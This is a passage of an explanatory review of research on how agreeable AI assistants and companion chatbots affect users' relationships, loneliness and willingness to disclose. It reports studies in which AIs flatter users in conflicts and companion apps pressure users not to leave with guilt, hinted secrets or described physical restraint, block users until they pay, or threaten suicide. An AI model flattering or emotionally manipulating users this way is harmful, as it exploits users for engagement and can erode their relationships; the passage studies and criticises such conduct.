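Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to test how agreement affects the people who receive it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas, at his brother's house, that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, cries for the rest of the day. Participants read an AI-written reply saying either that the man had not been in the wrong or that he had been insensitive. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated how right they had been. They also rated their willingness to apologise, make things better and change something about themselves, and the researchers combined these ratings into a repair score.

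The third experiment was closer to real use. Participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling off a guest list, and discussed it with an AI system for eight turns. All ratings used a seven-point scale, and the table compares people whose AI agreed with them with people whose AI did not:

| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling right | Difference in willingness to repair |
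|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real past conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about what had happened. In the live chat, the effect sizes estimated from the confidence intervals were about d = 0.63 for feeling right and d = −0.26 for willingness to repair, conventionally a medium and a small effect. In their letters, 75 per cent of participants whose AI had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose AI had agreed.

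The tone of a reply made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Criticism that opened with "Hey there" and sounded like a friend's was no less effective than the same criticism in a neutral voice. This supports separating warmth from agreement and suggests that making an assistant sound colder would not solve the problem. Participants trusted a reply less when a label led them to think it came from an AI, but the label did not change the reply's effect on either outcome. Replies influenced people more if they considered the adviser objective, which is a concern because they described the agreeing and disagreeing AIs as objective about equally often.

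An important limitation of all the experiments is that the AI in the comparison group was not neutral. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed it to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore show the difference between an AI that says the user was right and one that says the user was wrong, but they can't show how much either one changed people's minds.

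The reported percentages imply that willingness to repair in the live chat was roughly 4.4 after agreement and 4.9 after disagreement. If people would have scored 4.9 without any chat, the whole difference came from agreement making them less willing. If they would have scored 4.4, it came from disagreement making them more willing to apologise. The published comparison can't distinguish these two cases. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

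The live-chat study also does not establish who was at fault. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case. Some participants had probably behaved well, and an AI that insisted they were wrong would have misled them. Their being less willing to apologise is a loss only if they owed an apology. The experiments with imagined disputes provide stronger evidence on this point, because the Reddit community had at least judged the user to be in the wrong.

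All three experiments measured what people said they intended immediately afterwards. In a 2026 Stanford report, Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. A lower rating after one conversation is consistent with that worry, but losing a skill would take many missed conversations, and these experiments included only one.

### When the other AI stays neutral

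Ibrahim and colleagues later ran an experiment with 1,099 participants that comes closer to isolating agreement. It tested their suspicion that an agreeable AI turns users against the people they have quarrelled with, which could explain why, in their three-week trial, people with an agreeable AI became less satisfied with their social lives than people with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the agreeable AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral AI did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

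To make a neutral AI for their main studies, the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply without telling it whose side to take, then used a second request to remove any validating language. The need for this second step suggests that GPT-4o's ordinary replies were already somewhat agreeable.

The experiment was large enough to be informative. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the two versions, it had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17, which is smaller than either effect in the live chat. It could still have missed a very small effect. The measured outcomes also differed, since someone can understand a friend's disappointment and still not feel like apologising.

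With that caution, the most likely explanation of the two results is that disagreement caused much of the effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. People may start a conversation with their own side of the story fairly well settled, so an AI that agrees adds little, whereas one that disagrees gives them a reason to reconsider. Another possibility is that users took the neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues had found in their own trials, in which case the two groups received much the same message.

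Both explanations suggest that an assistant would need to say something on behalf of the absent person to make its users more willing to repair a quarrel, and that removing its flattery would not be enough. An exploratory analysis by Cheng and colleagues fits this. In the live chat, the agreeable AI raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, while the disagreeing AI raised it much more often.

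The two results also change what the critics can claim, because they suggest that any harm would come mostly from assistants replacing people who would have disagreed. An assistant that agrees with the woman may leave her no less likely to ring her friend if she would otherwise have spent the evening brooding alone. But if she would otherwise have rung a sister who tells her plainly that she owes an apology, she misses a conversation that might have changed her mind. The size of the harm would depend on how often assistants replace such conversations, which neither experiment measured.

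### Companions that start quarrels

Assistants and companions that agree with users about other people can still be demanding about themselves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps and looked for replies that put pressure on the user to stay:

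| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the first five apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative. In some, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at a secret or a photograph, claimed to need the user or described grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did none of this, so designers can avoid pressuring users at goodbye. The audit used simulated users and short chats, and long-standing users may see more or less manipulation.

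The tactics keep people talking, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 people, those who received a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them sent 3.6, and stayed for about 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a review of 250 conversations in which people had carried on, 75 per cent of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent replied politely. Some offered to come back later, as they might with a person who didn't want them to go.

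De Freitas argues that when a companion acts hurt, it draws on people's urge to look after anyone who seems distressed. If Lott and Hasselberger are right that nothing can go well or badly for such a system, only the company benefits from the user's care. In the farewell experiment, though, guilt did not explain why people stayed. They had used the companion for only 15 minutes, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens after a year of use.

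Agreeableness can be much worse in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said her companion would always tell her that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. She also described the companion quarrelling with her in an imaginary scene, where it played her professor, became obsessed with a male student sitting next to her, and repeatedly made her explain herself.

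Another participant's companion would block her after an argument until she won him back. Arguing quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. When a third participant tried to leave a character based on a mentally ill figure from a book, the character threatened to kill itself. The study is small, and some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. It does show that some of the products critics have in mind are not frictionless.

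Companies could reply that these quarrels supply the practice critics want. A user who has trouble saying no might learn something by telling a companion she is leaving and then leaving. The companion can't be hurt, and she can close the app if the conversation goes badly. Neither study tested whether users became better at saying no to other people, but the idea is reasonable and resembles the role-play in which an assistant plays an angry friend.

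The quarrels that Chen and Hiniker describe are poor practice for most other purposes. Conflict seems to help couples mainly when it deals with a serious problem, and a jealous scene about an invented classmate doesn't. When one participant told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, it apologised and then started again, so the apology repaired nothing. Another told her jealous companion that her real boyfriend was her "boy best friend", and it became a little friendlier. That could at most have taught her that hiding the truth calms a possessive partner.

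Chen and Hiniker fear that such companions teach young adults distorted scripts for intimacy. Their interviews can't establish that this happens, but the concern follows from the critics' argument that people learn from friction because it gives them feedback about how they treat others. If so, they can also learn the wrong things from feedback designed to keep them paying.

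## Finding out whether weeks of use change human relationships

One conversation with an agreeable assistant may not make the woman with the cancelled holiday less willing to ring her friend, but having one every other evening could still change how much she confides in people or enjoys their company. Researchers have looked for such changes by giving people chatbots for a few weeks and by surveying existing users over about a year.

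### How regular use could matter

Displacement is the simplest possibility. Regular use could also raise the woman's standards for other people. If the assistant seems to understand her at once, a friend who needs the whole story explained may start to feel like hard work. Regular use could also reduce her desire for company, as Zohar and colleagues fear when they compare loneliness to hunger.

Regular use might also help. Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between babies and their carers, and De Freitas applies it to AI companions. In this theory, a reliable source of comfort can act as a secure base that makes people feel safe enough to explore and pursue their goals. The woman might calm down with the assistant and then feel able to face her friend.

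Studies can partly tell these possibilities apart. If companions displace people, users should spend less time with others or confide in them less. If companions raise users' standards, users should be less satisfied with the same amount of contact. If companions reduce the desire for company, users should feel less lonely and then make less effort to see people. If companions serve as a secure base, users should end up with more or better contact. Some of these effects are opposite, so a study that reports only an average could miss them.

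### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

The most informative evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults in early 2026. They first asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal situation. People wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but they wanted practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a situation with an AI. The agreeable version gave them no more practical advice than a neutral one, but it gave them more understanding (d = 0.54) and more recognition (d = 0.73), the kinds of support the first group had wanted more from someone close to them.

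In a third study, 592 people talked to one of the two AIs, then imagined raising the same matter with a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to. Users of the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them than users of the other AI did (d = 0.18), as would be expected if the agreeable AI had raised their standards. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26), which could lead AI use to displace conversations with people. The researchers did not check whether the imagined conversations later took place or how hard they were.

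In the three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns, on topics chosen from a list of 16. The list focused on doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. An AI's agreement is most likely to matter in such cases, so the trial's effects may be larger than those of everyday use.

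| Outcome | Agreeable AI compared with neutral AI | d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close people, not the AI, for advice | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale | −0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | −0.08 |
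| Intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) | No detectable difference | 0.01 |

By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, which is evidence against displacement, at least over three weeks. But if the four groups were about equal in size, each d has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so the trial could have missed a small loss of time. The trial also measured how much time people spent together and not what they said, so it would not show whether the woman had lunch with her friend every week without ever mentioning what is troubling her.

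Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to the agreeable AI raising the standard by which people judge their relationships. People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, but among those who used the agreeable AI the gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. It may not have caused that difference, though, because the researchers randomised only which AI people used. Someone who had a bad week with friends might report feeling both less satisfied and less understood by people, which would narrow the gap even if her view of the AI stayed the same.

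The advice may also have contributed to the fall in satisfaction. The agreeable AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other two versions' advice, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow it. Ibrahim and colleagues call the fall perceptual rather than behavioural, because people spent as much time with others as before. But people can behave differently without changing how long they spend together. If the assistant persuades the woman that her friend is overreacting, their next lunch may go worse even if it lasts as long as usual.

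The effect is small by convention, and both groups were fairly satisfied with their social lives. The d of 0.20 is slightly larger than the usual formula would give because the researchers divided by the spread of people's three-week averages, which is narrower than the spread of their answers in any one week. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it heavily.

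The trial's other two groups provide only limited evidence about the effect of friction on relationships. People with the challenging AI felt less understood and found the AI less helpful than people with the agreeable one did. They were also less certain of their own views, but their emotional well-being was no different. The results for satisfaction and advice-seeking compare the agreeable AI with the neutral one, so they show the effect of affirmation, not of a lack of disagreement.

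The researchers tracked time with others and satisfaction during the three weeks, but the people without an AI completed only the first and last surveys. The satisfaction result therefore can't show whether the agreeable AI made people less satisfied than they would have been with no AI. Part of the difference could be a benefit of the neutral AI, which may have helped people get on with their friends by laying out several points of view.

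### Choosing agreement, and tiring of warmth

In the last of the five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three AIs without labels and choose one to continue with. The agreeable AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent or so expected from random choice. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

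The preference is real, but 45.4 per cent of people wanted one of the other two. Each trial conversation was only three turns long, so the study captured first impressions, which can fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people's preferences for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to vary its warmth, which is different from agreement. Some versions were "relationship-seeking", with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and others were cool and formal.

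In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to four points. Yet users of these versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and finished the month 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Across the trial, 23 per cent of people came to want their AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, one more person would show this pattern.

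None of this affected people's social health, a score that combined loneliness with contact with family and friends. The difference between the relationship-seeking and formal versions was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The trial was large enough for this null result to be convincing, so a warmer AI does not seem to make people much more or less lonely within a month. However, everyone in the trial used an AI every weekday, so it can't rule out an effect that warm and formal versions share. The researchers also followed 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so any difference between the groups could reflect who was in them.

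A finding by Kirk and colleagues does not fit well with the raised-standard explanation, which assumes that people feel well understood by the AI. In their trial, this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking versions, whereas it grew over three weeks in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The results may differ because the trials used different models, or because many of Kirk's participants were discussing British politics, where there may be less to understand about the user. Agreement may also keep making people feel understood after a chatty personality has lost its appeal.

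Gu and colleagues declined to draw a causal conclusion from a four-week trial published in 2025. The trial varied whether people typed or spoke to a chatbot and what they talked about. Participants could use the chatbot as much as they liked, so lonely people may have used it more.

### Chatbots against people, diaries and games

Other trials have compared chatbots with activities that don't involve a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student did the same one of three activities, which were texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence diary entry. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another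 student were less lonely at the end. Texting Sam was no better for loneliness than keeping the diary, although it left students in a less negative mood than writing did.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of empathy can't explain the result. The students were more likely to show care in return when they were texting a person, and Li suggests that having the chance to give support makes people feel that they matter. This fits the argument that a companion without needs leaves out part of a relationship. It gives less support to the idea that friction is what's missing, because two new students who exchange a few polite messages a day probably have little to argue about.

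De Freitas points out that the students in the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it was a weak example of an AI companion. A fellow student may also introduce someone to other friends, which a chatbot could not do. That is as much a reason why people are better company as a flaw in the comparison, but it means we can learn little from the result about texting itself.

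Experiments by De Freitas and three co-authors found that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred after each conversation but did not accumulate. The apparent conflict with the student trial may be due to when loneliness was measured. The experiments measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while Li and colleagues asked about loneliness before the fortnight and again on the fifteenth day. A companion could easily relieve loneliness each evening without making the person less lonely in general.

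That combination matters for the quieted-wish argument. A companion that doesn't lower loneliness for long could still reduce contact with friends, because people usually decide whether to ring someone when they feel bad. An assistant that soothes the woman from eight until ten every evening could keep her from ringing her friend, even if she wakes up as lonely as before and wants company again. No trial has tracked people closely enough to see whether this happens.

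The best evidence for a secure base is a six-week trial that De Freitas describes, in which students used a wellness-oriented AI companion. They became less lonely than students without the app and felt more connected to their university. But the comparison group received nothing, so the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better or from having a daily routine. Keeping a diary can provide some of that expectation and routine too, and in the trial by Li and colleagues it did as well as the chatbot. De Freitas calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative part of his case, because researchers have rarely compared companions with other kinds of support.

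Guingrich and Graziano (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigning 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Neither social health nor relationships differed significantly between the groups. However, with so few people, comparing final scores would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction.

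Guingrich and Graziano also compared people within the chatbot group. Those who wanted company more at the start saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. Participants rated this effect from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, but the main impact score was only the distance from 4. Someone who answered 6 because Replika had helped and someone who answered 2 because it had done harm would both score 2. The result therefore suggests which users might notice a change but doesn't show that the change is bad. People who see a chatbot as humanlike may also be more likely to believe that it has affected them.

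### Following users for a year

Trials of a few weeks could miss slow changes, so some researchers have surveyed people over longer periods without assigning chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. At any one time, 26 to 30 per cent had recently used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions.

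People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The order of events makes this better evidence than a single survey, but the study measured isolation with only one question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Dunn, in Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, suggests that the broader measure captures something slower to change. That is plausible, but we would also expect the same result if loneliness drives chatbot use and chatbots do little harm. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

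*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested displacement more directly. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardised association of −0.14 to −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two associations estimates how much chatbot involvement might lower well-being by reducing time with others. The result is about −0.02, so someone one standard deviation above average in involvement would have well-being only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower for this reason.

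More seriously, the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. They therefore know that heavier users spent less time with people, but not whether anyone's time with people had fallen. The same pattern would appear in the invented town, where a companion had no effect on anyone. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not return, and those who were happier or used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically, but no adjustment can replace the missing first measurement of time with people.

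Even if a study found that companion users had begun talking less to other people, it would need a comparison group to show whether the companion was the cause. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis by Pfeifer and Mehl of recordings from more than 2,000 people between 2005 and 2019. Each year, people spoke on average 338 fewer words a day than the year before, a total fall of 28 per cent before AI companions became common. If that trend has continued, companion users would talk to people less each year even if the companion had no effect.

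Other research relies on what users write about themselves. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports a study that found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the Reddit posts of Replika users than in those of comparison groups. The 18 users the researchers interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A comparison that matches users on their earlier posts can still miss such events, which may themselves cause distress.

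In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 248,830 Reddit posts for users' accounts of harm and benefit. They found signs of disrupted lives, such as damage to offline relationships or personal goals, most often when the companion acted as a coach (25 per cent) or guardian (19 per cent) rather than a lover. This suggests that a companion can displace human relationships without being a romantic partner, but people who post about their companions are not typical users, and the study has no comparison group of people without one.

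*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) surveyed 467 users in Britain and the United States and sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the AI mainly as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. The closer groups reported much more care and belonging from the relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with loneliness. A single survey can't show what the AI caused. Still, the results suggest that people can feel cared for by an AI companion and still notice that something is missing, which would leave them with a reason to contact a friend.

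### What the comparisons leave open

Placed side by side, the studies disagree less than their headlines do:

| Study | People and duration | What the others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults, 3 weeks | Neutral AI, challenging AI or no AI | Less social satisfaction than with neutral AI; same time with people |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Used a more formal AI | No difference in social health |
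| Four-week trial from 2025 | Adults, 4 weeks | Used a chatbot in other ways | Heavier users socialised less, but chose how much to use it |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, 2 weeks | Texted a student or kept a diary | Only texting a student lowered loneliness |
| Experiments by De Freitas and co-authors | Up to 1 week | Watched videos, wrote, or talked to a stranger, among others | Brief relief that did not accumulate |
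| Wellness companion trial | Students, 6 weeks | Nothing | Less loneliness, more connection to the university |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Played word games | No overall effect |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults, 12 months | No assigned comparison | Use predicted isolation but not lower social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 returning users, about 12 months | No assigned comparison | Heavier users saw people less |

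Chatbots tend to look helpful compared with doing nothing, about as helpful as a diary or a game over two or three weeks, and less helpful than a person. So the critics' third premise, that use reduces or spoils people's dealings with one another, depends heavily on what a user gives up to use the chatbot. The trials provide little evidence that a few weeks of moderate use reduces contact with people. There is somewhat better evidence that use raises the standard users hold other people to, but most of it comes from one research team, and the effects are small.

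All of these studies measured how people felt, what they intended or how they said they spent their time. None observed whether users had become better or worse at disagreeing with someone, apologising or mending a quarrel. The closest outcome in the three-week trial was intellectual humility, but people who consider themselves open to correction may still be hard to correct. The researchers also heard only from the users, not from people like the woman's friend, who might disagree with her about whether she had become harder to deal with.

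An experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, came closer to measuring what people do. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI system, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, but they did not rate it as having gone better or worse. Dunn thinks the main benefit is working out how to begin. This is good evidence that an assistant can help people face friction when they use it for that purpose, but the study doesn't show whether it helps more than a friend's advice or written notes, or how it affects people who only want comfort.

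The trials are also short, with the longest running six weeks, and the year-long studies were not randomised. A skill practised since childhood is unlikely to fade noticeably in six weeks of ten-minute conversations, so the lack of visible damage is only mildly reassuring. Benefits could also be slow to appear, as they were for the couples who spoke plainly in the study by Overall and colleagues, and a six-week trial would miss most of them.

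## Weighing what people gain from a listener who does not judge

The critics' fourth premise is that nothing users gain makes up for what they lose. Defenders usually reply that people can tell an AI system things they could tell no one else. The woman who cancelled the holiday, for example, is still too ashamed to tell her friend or her sister that she couldn't afford it. If she tells an assistant, she will at least have said it once.

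### Why people hold back

In *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues give two reasons why patients withhold information from their doctors. Patients fear the doctor will think badly of them, and they try to make a good impression by reporting only what reflects well on them. As a result, the doctor may treat the wrong problem.

People can be less honest when another person is in the room, and also when they believe someone is judging their answers as they give them. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method that removes only that belief. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will open the envelope later.

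Disclosure is supposed to help the person who makes it in several ways. It can bring relief, and putting a trouble into words can make it easier to think about. It can also bring people closer. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen as people tell each other more things, and more intimate ones. Finally, disclosure can let other people help with a problem they wouldn't otherwise know about.

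Closeness and practical help usually require a human listener, but relief and clearer thinking don't obviously require one, and a diary may provide some of both. After her late-night confession, the woman may feel better and may see that she kept quiet more out of shame than because of money. But her friend still thinks she was careless and hasn't had a chance to suggest a cheaper week somewhere else.

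### What earlier experiments found

Researchers noticed long before chatbots that people admit more to computers. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1973 study in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly when a computer asked them. They also cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, who found that people disclosed more in computerised assessments than in traditional ones, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Weisband and Kiesler attributed this partly to "an illusion of privacy".

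Those computers expressed no more sympathy than a paper form. Gratch and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine could express sympathy without making people feel judged. They recruited 239 adults to talk to SimSensei, an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and made remarks like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated and others that a colleague in another room was watching and controlling it. In both groups, a person really did control the interviewer in some sessions.

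Participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 on the researchers' scale) and did less to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Neither score depended on whether a person was actually operating it. One participant who knew about the observers complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

The effect on fear of judgement is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper gives an effect size of d = 0.75, but the reported test statistic implies about half that (2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.39), close to the 0.37 it gives for impression management. The analysis covered only 154 people because the researchers excluded some sessions, including those of anyone who did not believe what they had been told about the interviewer. The questionnaires measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed.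 Gale Lucas, who led a related journal paper, went further in a USC statement, which reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

In the comparison condition, an unseen stranger listened from the next room, which would make most people guarded. Removing her achieves less than outperforming a trusted friend would.

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) compared the two kinds of listener more evenly. Every participant exchanged messages with a person, but the researchers told some of them that it was a chatbot, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. People randomly assigned to discuss a worry felt better and more understood than those assigned to discuss their schedule for the day, whether they thought they were talking to a person or a machine. They also disclosed as much to the supposed chatbot as to a person,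 but no more.

Ho cautioned that the chatbots of the time could not reply as well as the person who had played the chatbot. That objection is now much weaker, at least for short exchanges. A recent meta-analysis, cited in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), found that people rate short empathic replies from AI systems above those from humans (d = 0.55).

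### What happens with current models

In three studies by Shi and colleagues, 1,951 people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI system or another participant. They expected humans to be more judgmental than AI (d = 0.71) but also more supportive (d = 0.43). However, the people who chose a human expected humans and AI to be about equally non-judgmental. An AI listener therefore seems to remove an obstacle that many people don't feel.

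In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human, so only some got the listener they wanted. Participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for an AI. The human listeners were strangers who had the same instruction to be supportive, so the comparison of replies is fair, but it is a poor guide to how the woman would get on with her sister.

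Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) looked for the older effect and did not find it. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, they had 373 people imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor by text or a chatbot. The conversation was the same in all three cases and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?"

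| Imagined listener | How uninhibited people felt | Willingness to disclose | Agreement that the listener was a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in person | 4.76 | 4.78 | 3.10 |
| Doctor by text | 4.52 | 4.23 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 4.44 | 3.85 | 5.92 |

People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot, and they were less willing to disclose to it than to a doctor in person (d = 0.59). Alsaad and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes medical matters, distrust of the machine outweighs any comfort it offers.

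The result deserves some weight, but it comes from an imagined conversation, and people may type things at midnight that they would not expect to. The last column also shows a problem with the middle group. Its members scored 5.12 out of 7 for thinking they had dealt with a machine, so many of them apparently didn't believe there was a doctor. The in-person doctor was therefore the only convincing human in the experiment. Someone who hears voices probably also wants treatment, which a doctor can arrange, whereas the woman with the holiday wants to stop feeling ashamed of her bank balance and may not need a professional for that.

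People can also make less effort when no human is listening. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), an AI system interviewed 15 participants, and five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was evaluating them. One, who spoke English as a second language, was glad that the system never seemed confused. But others gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to keep a human listener engaged. People explain themselves better when a friend looks puzzled or bored, and they lose this small benefit of friction when they talk to an AI that never does.

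Closeness may depend even more on who people think is listening. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that AI-written replies made people feel closer to their partner than human-written ones did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. The AI's replies revealed more about their supposed author, and people felt closer to partners who revealed more (r = 0.24). Since the AI had no life to reveal, that closeness came from a false belief. Users who know they are talking to a machine should expect to feel less close.

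### What users tell an AI and no one else

Interviews show what is at stake better than average scores do. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with people with mental health disorders who used large language models. One found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with an AI than with a therapist or GP. Another sometimes felt that a thought was too stupid to type out, then reasoned that "it doesn't matter — it's just AI". Several turned to AI when they felt they were a burden to family and friends.

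The wish not to be a burden also appears in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of an AI system for improving health habits. Participants used a diary feature to write about anxiety and the death of a relative, and one said they had shared things they "wouldn't want to bother" their friends with. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. They found that users of both were drawn to what the researchers call "inexhaustible tolerance".

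Patience with repetition is different from not judging. A kind friend might not judge a woman at all and still get tired if she rang about the same quarrel for the ninth evening running. Some disclosures do little damage to a friendship but take up a lot of a friend's time, and an assistant can listen to these without burdening anyone the user knows. A recently bereaved man whose friends have stopped asking may gain more from this patience than from not being judged.

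These accounts can't show how many users tell an AI secrets they tell no one else, or whether doing so helped them. The participants had chosen to use the systems, or at least agreed to try them, and people who had a bad experience may not volunteer for interviews. But the accounts do show that the gain is real for some people, and that it involves things like grief and sexual fears, which are hard to dismiss as trivial.

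The comfort also rests partly on a mistake about privacy. Shi and colleagues found that people considered an AI somewhat more confidential than a human listener (d = 0.17), and most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) did nothing to protect their privacy during emotional conversations. Yet 237 Character.AI users gave researchers 464,687 messages from their chat histories. Chats that users can export are stored somewhere, and a company may keep the woman's confession long after her sister would have forgotten it.

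### Why heavier disclosure goes with lower well-being

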